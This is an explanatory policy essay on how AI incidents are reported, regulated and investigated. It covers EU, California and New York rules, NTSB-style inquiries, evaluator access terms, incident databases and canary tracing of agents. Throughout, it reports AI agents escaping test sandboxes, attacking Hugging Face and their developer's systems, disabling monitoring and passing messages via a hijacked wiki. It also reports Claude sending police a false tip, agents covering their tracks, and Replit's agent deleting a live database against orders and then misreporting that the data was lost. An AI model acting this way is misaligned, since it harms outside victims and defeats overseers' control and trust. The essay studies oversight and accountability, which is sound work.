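Article 73 of the Act sets another reporting duty, for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets access to essential services. People often confuse it with the duty for general-purpose models, but draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the two separately. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that Article 73 reports go to the national authorities that police product safety, not to the AI Office. The usual deadline is fifteen days, but it is ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law.

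Companies were due to start complying in August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems that summer. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

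Even then, it wouldn't cover most of the cases described so far, because neither buying hinges nor a cybersecurity test is on the list of high-risk uses.

### The Commission's first test

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack and also announced it publicly. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so the Code's five-day reporting deadline was 25 July.

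A second report concerns a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, or even when the time allowed for reporting began.

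On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

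By November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

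A fine could still be a long way off. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined X two years later. On the same timetable, a decision about the Hugging Face attack would come around the end of 2028. But the requests have already made both companies answer questions, and X was also under pressure to change long before it was fined.

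### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The companies' best defence is that the Act doesn't apply to testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers are still using for research or prototyping.

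Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing and that its drafters never anticipated escapes. Scannell thinks it would be a stretch to say that an agent has been "put into service" because it broke out of a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that it applies once a model has escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

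Scannell's argument fits the Act's wording better. The exemption depends on whether a model is on the market, and nothing in it ends the exemption when a test harms somebody outside the laboratory. The Act does withdraw the exemption for "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside.

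The Commission has other arguments, some stronger than the virus comparison. Arnold and Llerena note that the agents ran on two models, an unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol. If customers in the EU could already use Sol in July, OpenAI can't easily claim that it had not yet reached the market. OpenAI might answer that the test version was different because it lacked the usual safeguards, but the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

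Article 55, the European Union's rule for models with systemic risk, also requires developers to reduce risks from developing a model, not only from selling or using it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would punish a company that already sells powerful models in Europe for poor risk assessment, without having to regulate the test itself.

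The exemption is weaker still for ordinary internal work. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a developer builds into its own system and puts into service generally counts as being on the market. Models used for purely internal processes are excepted, unless they pose systemic risk. An agent that does a company's accounts could therefore fall under the Act even if nobody outside the company can buy it.

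I expect the Commission would win a dispute over a model that was already on sale but would struggle if the model was still completely experimental. Bastians and Herbosch likewise argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI could also argue that the attack came three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The duty to report already applied in July, but a court would have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did before August.

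### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

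New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Arnold and Llerena find that New York, California and Illinois, which has a similar law called SB 315, define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
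- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far smaller, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena question whether it does in their July analysis. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, and OpenAI hadn't designed it to provoke deception. Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish, because stealing test answers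 falls far short of harm on that scale. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Facts that came out later somewhat strengthen the case for reporting. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and other agents inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The conduct fit those categories but fell far short of the scale the definition requires. A cautious lawyer would have told OpenAI to file a report. If it did, the public may not know, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

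The false tip in Philadelphia is an easier case. Claude deceived the police rather than its developer, a spam filter caught the message, and nobody was injured. The incident would not have been reportable in California or New York, and the EU's definition requires serious harm. Even if detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, the American laws would have required a report only if somebody was physically hurt.

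The table compares the deadlines and applies each threshold to both cases.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline | Hugging Face | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, unless the research exemption applies | No serious harm |
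| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not a high-risk system | Not a high-risk system |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at imminent risk | Arguable | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not yet in force, otherwise arguable | Not yet in force, otherwise no |

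The American reports also contain much less than the European ones. Under SB 53, a developer reports the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California would not have learned from such a report how the agents got out or what the on-call staff knew. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to write more detailed rules and investigate after a report arrives. They would also base the duty to report on whether an event is surprising, shows dangerous abilities or exposes a security failure, without waiting for mass harm.

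Two other parts of SB 53 may be more useful in a case like OpenAI's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A state lawyer could then ask why an escape contradicted what the company had said about its own tests, without first having to decide whether an agent had "deceived" anyone.

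### Senator Hawley's inquiry and the powers of Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Congress can ask about anything that might inform a new law, so an incident doesn't have to meet a statutory threshold first. Hawley could ask about the message board or the decision to restart the tests even if SB 53 covered neither.

A letter from a single senator has no legal force, but a committee can subpoena documents or testimony. Courts very rarely block these subpoenas, and refusing to comply can be a crime. Lying to Congress is also a crime. With a two-thirds vote, a committee can ask a court to order a witness to testify despite the right against self-incrimination. Prosecutors then can't use that testimony against the witness. An engineer who ignored a warning might testify on those terms, although this immunity can make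 a later prosecution much harder.

Hearings are also public, unlike grand juries and most dealings with the AI Office. But Congress cannot fine OpenAI for the break-in or compensate Hugging Face, and an inquiry can slow down when elections change who runs the committees. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so Hawley's party will lose control of the Senate's committees in January. The new majority will decide whether the questions to OpenAI continue.

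### Too few staff, too many authorities

Critics doubt that agencies have enough staff for this work. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

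Anthropic's September search, just one search at one company, illustrates the workload. Its first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Forty officials, each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, would need about 480 working days, or nearly two years, to get through them.

Regulators can make the company search, demand to know how it searched, and check a sample, rather than do all the reading themselves. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models. But it needs enough skilled people to notice when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, and an official who had only the company's report could not have known. Uuk describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare.

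The other common objection is that too many authorities are investigating the same events. The FBI and the AI Office both received reports of the Hugging Face attack, and California, Alabama and a group of fifteen state attorneys general each made demands of OpenAI. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny. With Hawley's inquiry, that makes at least seven separate efforts. Each authority may end up with only part of the record, and engineers who could be fixing the sandbox spend their time answering similar questions.

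Some of this duplication is useful. California says OpenAI gave it little beyond public information, and the AI Office found OpenAI's voluntary documents inadequate. If only one authority had been interested in the case, OpenAI might have had less reason to cooperate. The waste comes mostly from different forms and deadlines and from rules against sharing information. The three states' common definition is a start, and SB 53 allows California to accept reports made under an equivalent federal law if Congress passes one. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict agencies from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. They also note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign an agreement to protect it.

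The deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, a problem that more staff and better coordination wouldn't fix. Anthropic's agent broke into another organisation's system in January, but a five-day deadline would have started in August, when the company found the transcripts. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip well within 15 days of finding it, but the tip was by then 81 days old. A company that rarely searches its records can meet every deadline and still leave victims uninformed for months. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum standards for the assessments behind them so that companies gain nothing by looking less carefully. For agents under test, one standard could be a monthly search of the activity logs for contact with outside systems.

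## The case for accident investigation without blame, and for shared incident records

When a regulator can fine a company for its mistakes, the company's staff have a reason to say little about them. In aviation, one body finds out why an aircraft crashed and publishes its findings for every airline, while other authorities handle punishment and compensation. Supporters of this model want someone with no power to penalise OpenAI's on-call staff to ask them why they let the test run on in June.

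### A warning that never reached TWA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had an internal programme for pilots to report such errors and warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

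The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. It has received around two million, and it removes names before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

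International rules apply the same thinking to crashes. Under the treaty annex that governs accident investigation, the only purpose of an inquiry is to prevent future accidents, and countries must restrict the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings. The argument is that people will tell an investigator more if the investigator can't punish them, and that the lessons should go to everyone who might repeat the mistake. People dispute how far fear of liability keeps engineers at AI companies from speaking, but the case for sharing lessons doesn't depend on that.

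### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, along with serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board is independent of the transport regulators, whose own failings often contribute to the accidents it investigates. It can't make rules or fine anyone, but it can issue recommendations. The Department of Transportation has to respond within 90 days to those addressed to it, but may refuse to carry them out.

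An NTSB investigator leads each major inquiry and sets up groups to examine subjects such as the engines or the crew's performance. Companies and other bodies join these groups as "parties". A party must have had people or products involved in the accident and must supply technical experts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The NTSB relies on this system because nobody knows a new aircraft as well as its manufacturer does. AI developers likewise know their new models best.

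Parties help gather the facts and may propose conclusions, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. The NTSB can also expel a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash before investigators checked it. Tesla said it had left voluntarily. RAND researchers who studied the system for the NTSB around 2000 warned that companies facing large lawsuits had an obvious reason to steer an inquiry.

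The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter the site, and examine and test the wreckage, whether or not the parties cooperate. It gives up the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General concludes that someone may have caused the accident by a deliberate crime. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, it looked like an attack by criminals. Under a similar rule for AI, accident investigators would probably have had to wait until OpenAI came forward five days later.

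A federal statute also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil action for damages, but it doesn't mention criminal trials. Under the NTSB's regulations, the bar covers the agency's analysis and its finding of probable cause. Claimants can still use investigators' factual reports and question the investigators under oath about what they saw, but not about their opinions.

So the protection is narrower than the phrase "no blame" suggests, and narrower still for AI companies. The non-profit LASST asked for an injunction against OpenAI, and California asked mainly for penalties and an injunction. Neither is suing for damages in the ordinary sense, so even if Congress copied the NTSB's rule word for word into an AI law, OpenAI probably could not rely on it in either case.

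### What the NTSB found at Uber

The prosecution that followed Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 focused on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and her phone use. The NTSB also found that her distraction was the probable cause. But it investigated for 20 months, with Uber as a party to the investigation, and most of what it learned was about the company.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between them. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. They also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms. Volvo, which built the car,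 had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

In 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which left nobody to notice a driver looking down. It had cameras facing the drivers but seldom reviewed the video, and it had no safety division. The NTSB attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture, which it named as a contributing factor along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety assessment from every company testing automated cars, and asked Arizona to make companies apply before they began testing.

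None of this contradicted the prosecutor, who had asked only whether anyone had committed a crime. Investigators in a similar inquiry at OpenAI would ask who had the authority to stop a run, how the on-call staff interpreted a message board between agents, and whether anyone was under pressure to restart the tests on 7 July. Those questions matter to every company that runs such tests, whatever the answers imply for OpenAI's liability.

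### Britain's statutory inspectors

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary appoints statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. The Act created this role before many such incidents had happened. The inspectors' purpose under the Act is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions, and obstructing them is an offence.

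The Act also ensures that inspectors have somebody to question. It requires each authorised vehicle to have a company responsible for how it drives, and a licensed operator to oversee journeys on which no one in the vehicle is in charge. An inspector therefore starts with the names of the responsible companies. An investigator looking into the anonymous traffic that brought down the hinge supplier's website would have no such names. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how the inspectors will work in practice.

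### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended both mandatory and voluntary incident reporting and an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents.

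METR made a more detailed proposal shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests retraining the model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower first inquiries to release the basic facts sooner.

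METR describes what a good investigation would involve, but its proposal relies on companies agreeing to be investigated. Some critics of the terms OpenAI set for its outside investigators want a law requiring companies to submit to an inquiry after a severe enough incident.

Congress has so far focused more on testing and reporting than on investigation. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have to tell Congress about the most serious ones within 48 hours. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a single Republican sponsor and no progress beyond referral to a House committee. The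 FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, combines transparency and reporting with independent evaluation. These bills would give the government more information about AI companies, but evaluating a model before release is a different job from reconstructing an incident afterward.

The United States has already tried something close to this for computer security. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB. Its members came from government and from security and technology companies. In April 2024, it published a report on how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through Microsoft's servers. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate, the same sort of finding the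 NTSB made about Uber. Microsoft promised changes.

The board had no subpoena power, so it could do this only because Microsoft cooperated. The Biden administration asked Congress to grant that power. Industry representatives objected that subpoenas would make a cooperative exercise adversarial, while other critics worried that some members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Congress never established the board in law. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. To avoid the same end, an AI board would need a statute, full-time investigators and the power to compel evidence.

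Some objections would remain even with a better statute. Investigators usually learn of an aircraft crash within hours, but Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own break-ins. Investigators can measure aircraft wreckage, whereas explaining an agent's choice may require experiments that only the model's developer can run. Somebody would also have to decide which incidents deserved an inquiry. The NTSB looks at even small aircraft accidents, but no board could examine every case of a purchasing agent flooding a website.

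### The case for letting companies investigate themselves

The developer usually investigates now, because it already has the evidence and can question its own staff without a subpoena. It can also be faster: OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after admitting its role, while the NTSB took 20 months to investigate a case involving one car.

Developers also have skills and equipment that few outsiders can match. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tested its suspicion that flawed training tasks had taught its models to cheat and so played a part in its own incidents. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then tested that model in simulations of the summer's break-ins. A government investigator could hardly have done this in August without Anthropic's models,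 computers and training data.

A company can also act immediately on what it learns. By the end of August Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to probe or escape its test environment before they run. It had also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt a set of practices. One is to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as statements about the test ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents that statement was false, and Anthropic thinks it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

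But Anthropic could ask this only of its own partners. It had no standing to make recommendations to OpenAI or Google, and no regulator had to reply to it.

The greater weakness is that a company decides what to investigate about itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed the case closely, praised some of the practical steps in OpenAI's report, but in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says that its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. The NTSB would have regarded those processes as central.

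The outside investigators couldn't fill this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI excluded the earlier escapes, the attack on its own systems, its own investigation and its planned fixes from the outside investigation. The investigators had seven questions to answer about what the agents did and why. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job.

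Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They were also under pressure because METR can investigate only where a company invites it in. They acknowledge knowing that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting anyone again, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a statutory right of entry wouldn't have had to consider future invitations.

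The length of the visit also mattered. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice after they questioned how it had put together the data and pointed out gaps. They did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a phase of a project. If the work had ended on schedule, they would have misunderstood who was organising much of the activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for the extra visits, which it didn't have to offer.

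### The terms on which outsiders work

Both companies have since brought in outsiders for longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Most of them will look for dangerous behaviour in models and weaknesses in safeguards. They would be on the premises, or at least familiar with the systems, when an incident happened, although investigating incidents isn't their task.

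The main arrangements differ in how much outsiders can see and in who controls what they publish.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | About 1,300 transcripts and a message board, over six days on site | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto or redact (it did neither) |
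| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and information, for six staff | Redact non-public information, but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records and approved employees, for six staff | Request redactions of confidential information, and decline to confirm what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Request redactions, and block any results on internal-only models |

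OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI engaged to help validate its key findings about the July attack, was instead an adviser. Advisers normally report to the client, who decides what to make public.

Losing its veto over outside evaluators' reports may constrain a company less than it seems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the older terms, when Anthropic had a veto, and the company only suggested minor changes. The newer arrangement drew attention because, as the headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) put it, the company could no longer silence the evaluators. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a major assessment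 of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, under that arrangement, yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to list what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Some of those redactions may have been justified, since METR had seen far more than for the August review and so had more secrets to keep. The NTSB also handles trade secrets, but it decides itself what to disclose, after hearing from the company, and normally puts the factual evidence behind its report in a public file.

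A more serious gap in the terms is that Transluce may publish results only about released models, although it may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under these terms, Transluce could have found that such a model was prone to breaking out and been unable to tell the public. It could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested but didn't get, and it acknowledges that the pilot doesn't amount to employee-level access.

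Apollo Research's staff can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which also forbid OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. Even so, this is close to the reverse of aviation's approach. NTSB investigators can use an engineer's admission of a mistake, while Apollo might have to leave out a similar admission from an engineer at OpenAI.

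The engineer may not get to speak to an assessor at all. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

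Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

The October arrangement at Anthropic looks the best of these for investigating an incident, because METR's staff can use internal tools over a long period and can publish an unwelcome conclusion. Continuous presence also gives outsiders a chance to notice problems before a model is finished. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model before its release could never have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Someone reading OpenAI's training transcripts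 in May might have seen the agents' first notes to one another. The weakness of all these arrangements is that the company invited the outsiders and can decide not to renew the invitation.

### What incident databases collect

Most AI incidents will never be investigated, but voluntary databases are meant to ensure that they are at least recorded. Three such databases are widely used.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020 and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. Editors check each report and group those about the same event under a single number. Volunteers and researchers then label some entries with categories such as the kind of harm or the likely technical failure. The numbering passed 1,000 in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 362 new incidents in the database for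 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

Unlike the AI Incident Database, which uses editors, the OECD's monitor uses software to scan news articles from around the world. The software picks out articles that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard and sorts them by severity, industry and type of harm. It finds several hundred a month. The British consultant Charlie Pownall started the third database, AIAAIC, in 2019. Its volunteers also record controversies in which nobody has shown any harm, such as a protest against a facial recognition system. By 2025 it had well over a thousand entries.

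One database records about as many cases in a month as another does in a year. The totals therefore reflect how each database collects cases more than how often AI goes wrong. To make such records easier to compare, the OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include the harm, the people affected, the model and its data. Only seven are compulsory, because someone filling in the form from a newspaper report can't be expected to know which data a company trained its model on.

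An incident from July 2025 shows how much this leaves out. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. The case is number 1152 in the AI Incident Database, where the entry has a date, a summary, the names of the parties and links to news coverage.

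Nearly all of that coverage relies on Lemkin's own posts and a public apology from Replit's chief executive. A reader can learn what was lost and that Replit promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. An investigator would want the activity log, the exact model, the full instructions and the permissions that let the agent delete data. Many newspapers repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but the model produced that text afterwards, when Lemkin asked it what had happened, and it may have little to do with the cause.

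Press reports can also get a central fact wrong when reporters lack inside evidence. The Decoder, like most outlets, reported that the purpose of the Hugging Face attack was to steal test answers. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. A database entry written in July would give the first explanation, and someone would have to correct it later.

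The press covers only what it hears about, and no journalist would have written about the hinge supplier's lost weekend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew instead on information from inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their best internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had covered their tracks. But the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. Investigators with inside access get much better evidence than they could from newspapers, but they are much less free to share it.

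NASA's scheme avoids this choice by removing the names. AI companies have their own private channel. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Yet Anthropic did not search its records until OpenAI's public disclosure in July prompted it to.

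## The case for making every agent traceable

Accident investigators usually know whose aircraft has crashed, because every aircraft carries a registration number. AI agents have no equivalent. Supporters of traceability argue that police, courts, regulators and accident investigators must wait until somebody links the harmful act to an account, and that the industry should build in this link before anything goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an aircraft's number also leads to its maintenance and incident history, and that a serial number helps a manufacturer recall a faulty product.

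Authorities and claimants can take some steps before they know who is responsible. The FBI can open a case against an unknown intruder, and a claimant in California can sue defendants whose names aren't yet known. But nobody can question an unknown company's engineers, fine the company or make it pay compensation, and a model host can't suspend an account it hasn't found.

### Why neither side can make the link alone

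The hinge supplier can see the flood of requests and the model host can see the account, but neither sees both. Even a willing host would struggle to find the right session, because thousands may be running at once and nothing marks this one as the cause of an outage.

Chocron and colleagues argue that tracing agents by hand won't keep up, citing the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which analyses reported software flaws. Reports rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, a record, and its backlog still grew. Nobody knows whether harm by agents will grow as fast, but the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025.

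### Tracing the hinge agent with a canary

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no help from the agent or its deployer. Someone places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent normally passes whatever it reads to the model as input, so the canary ends up in the model host's logs, alongside the account the agent uses.

Only an authority that model hosts have agreed to deal with can start a trace. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. Suppose the company that runs the supplier's web servers has this status, and the supplier calls it on Saturday morning. The trace then takes four steps:

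1. The web company adds a line to the error page, "Quote reference HX-7Q419K", and waits for the agent to load it.
2. It notes that the agent did so at 10:14:05, and allows 30 seconds either side for queues and badly set clocks.
3. It sends the code and the one-minute window to each participating model host, which searches the text its models received during that minute.
4. One host finds the code in a session on the furniture maker's account. It can warn the customer or suspend the account itself, and give the name to investigators who have the legal right to it.

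The outage could end on Saturday morning instead of Monday. The web company never sees other customers' sessions, and the furniture maker didn't have to register its agent beforehand.

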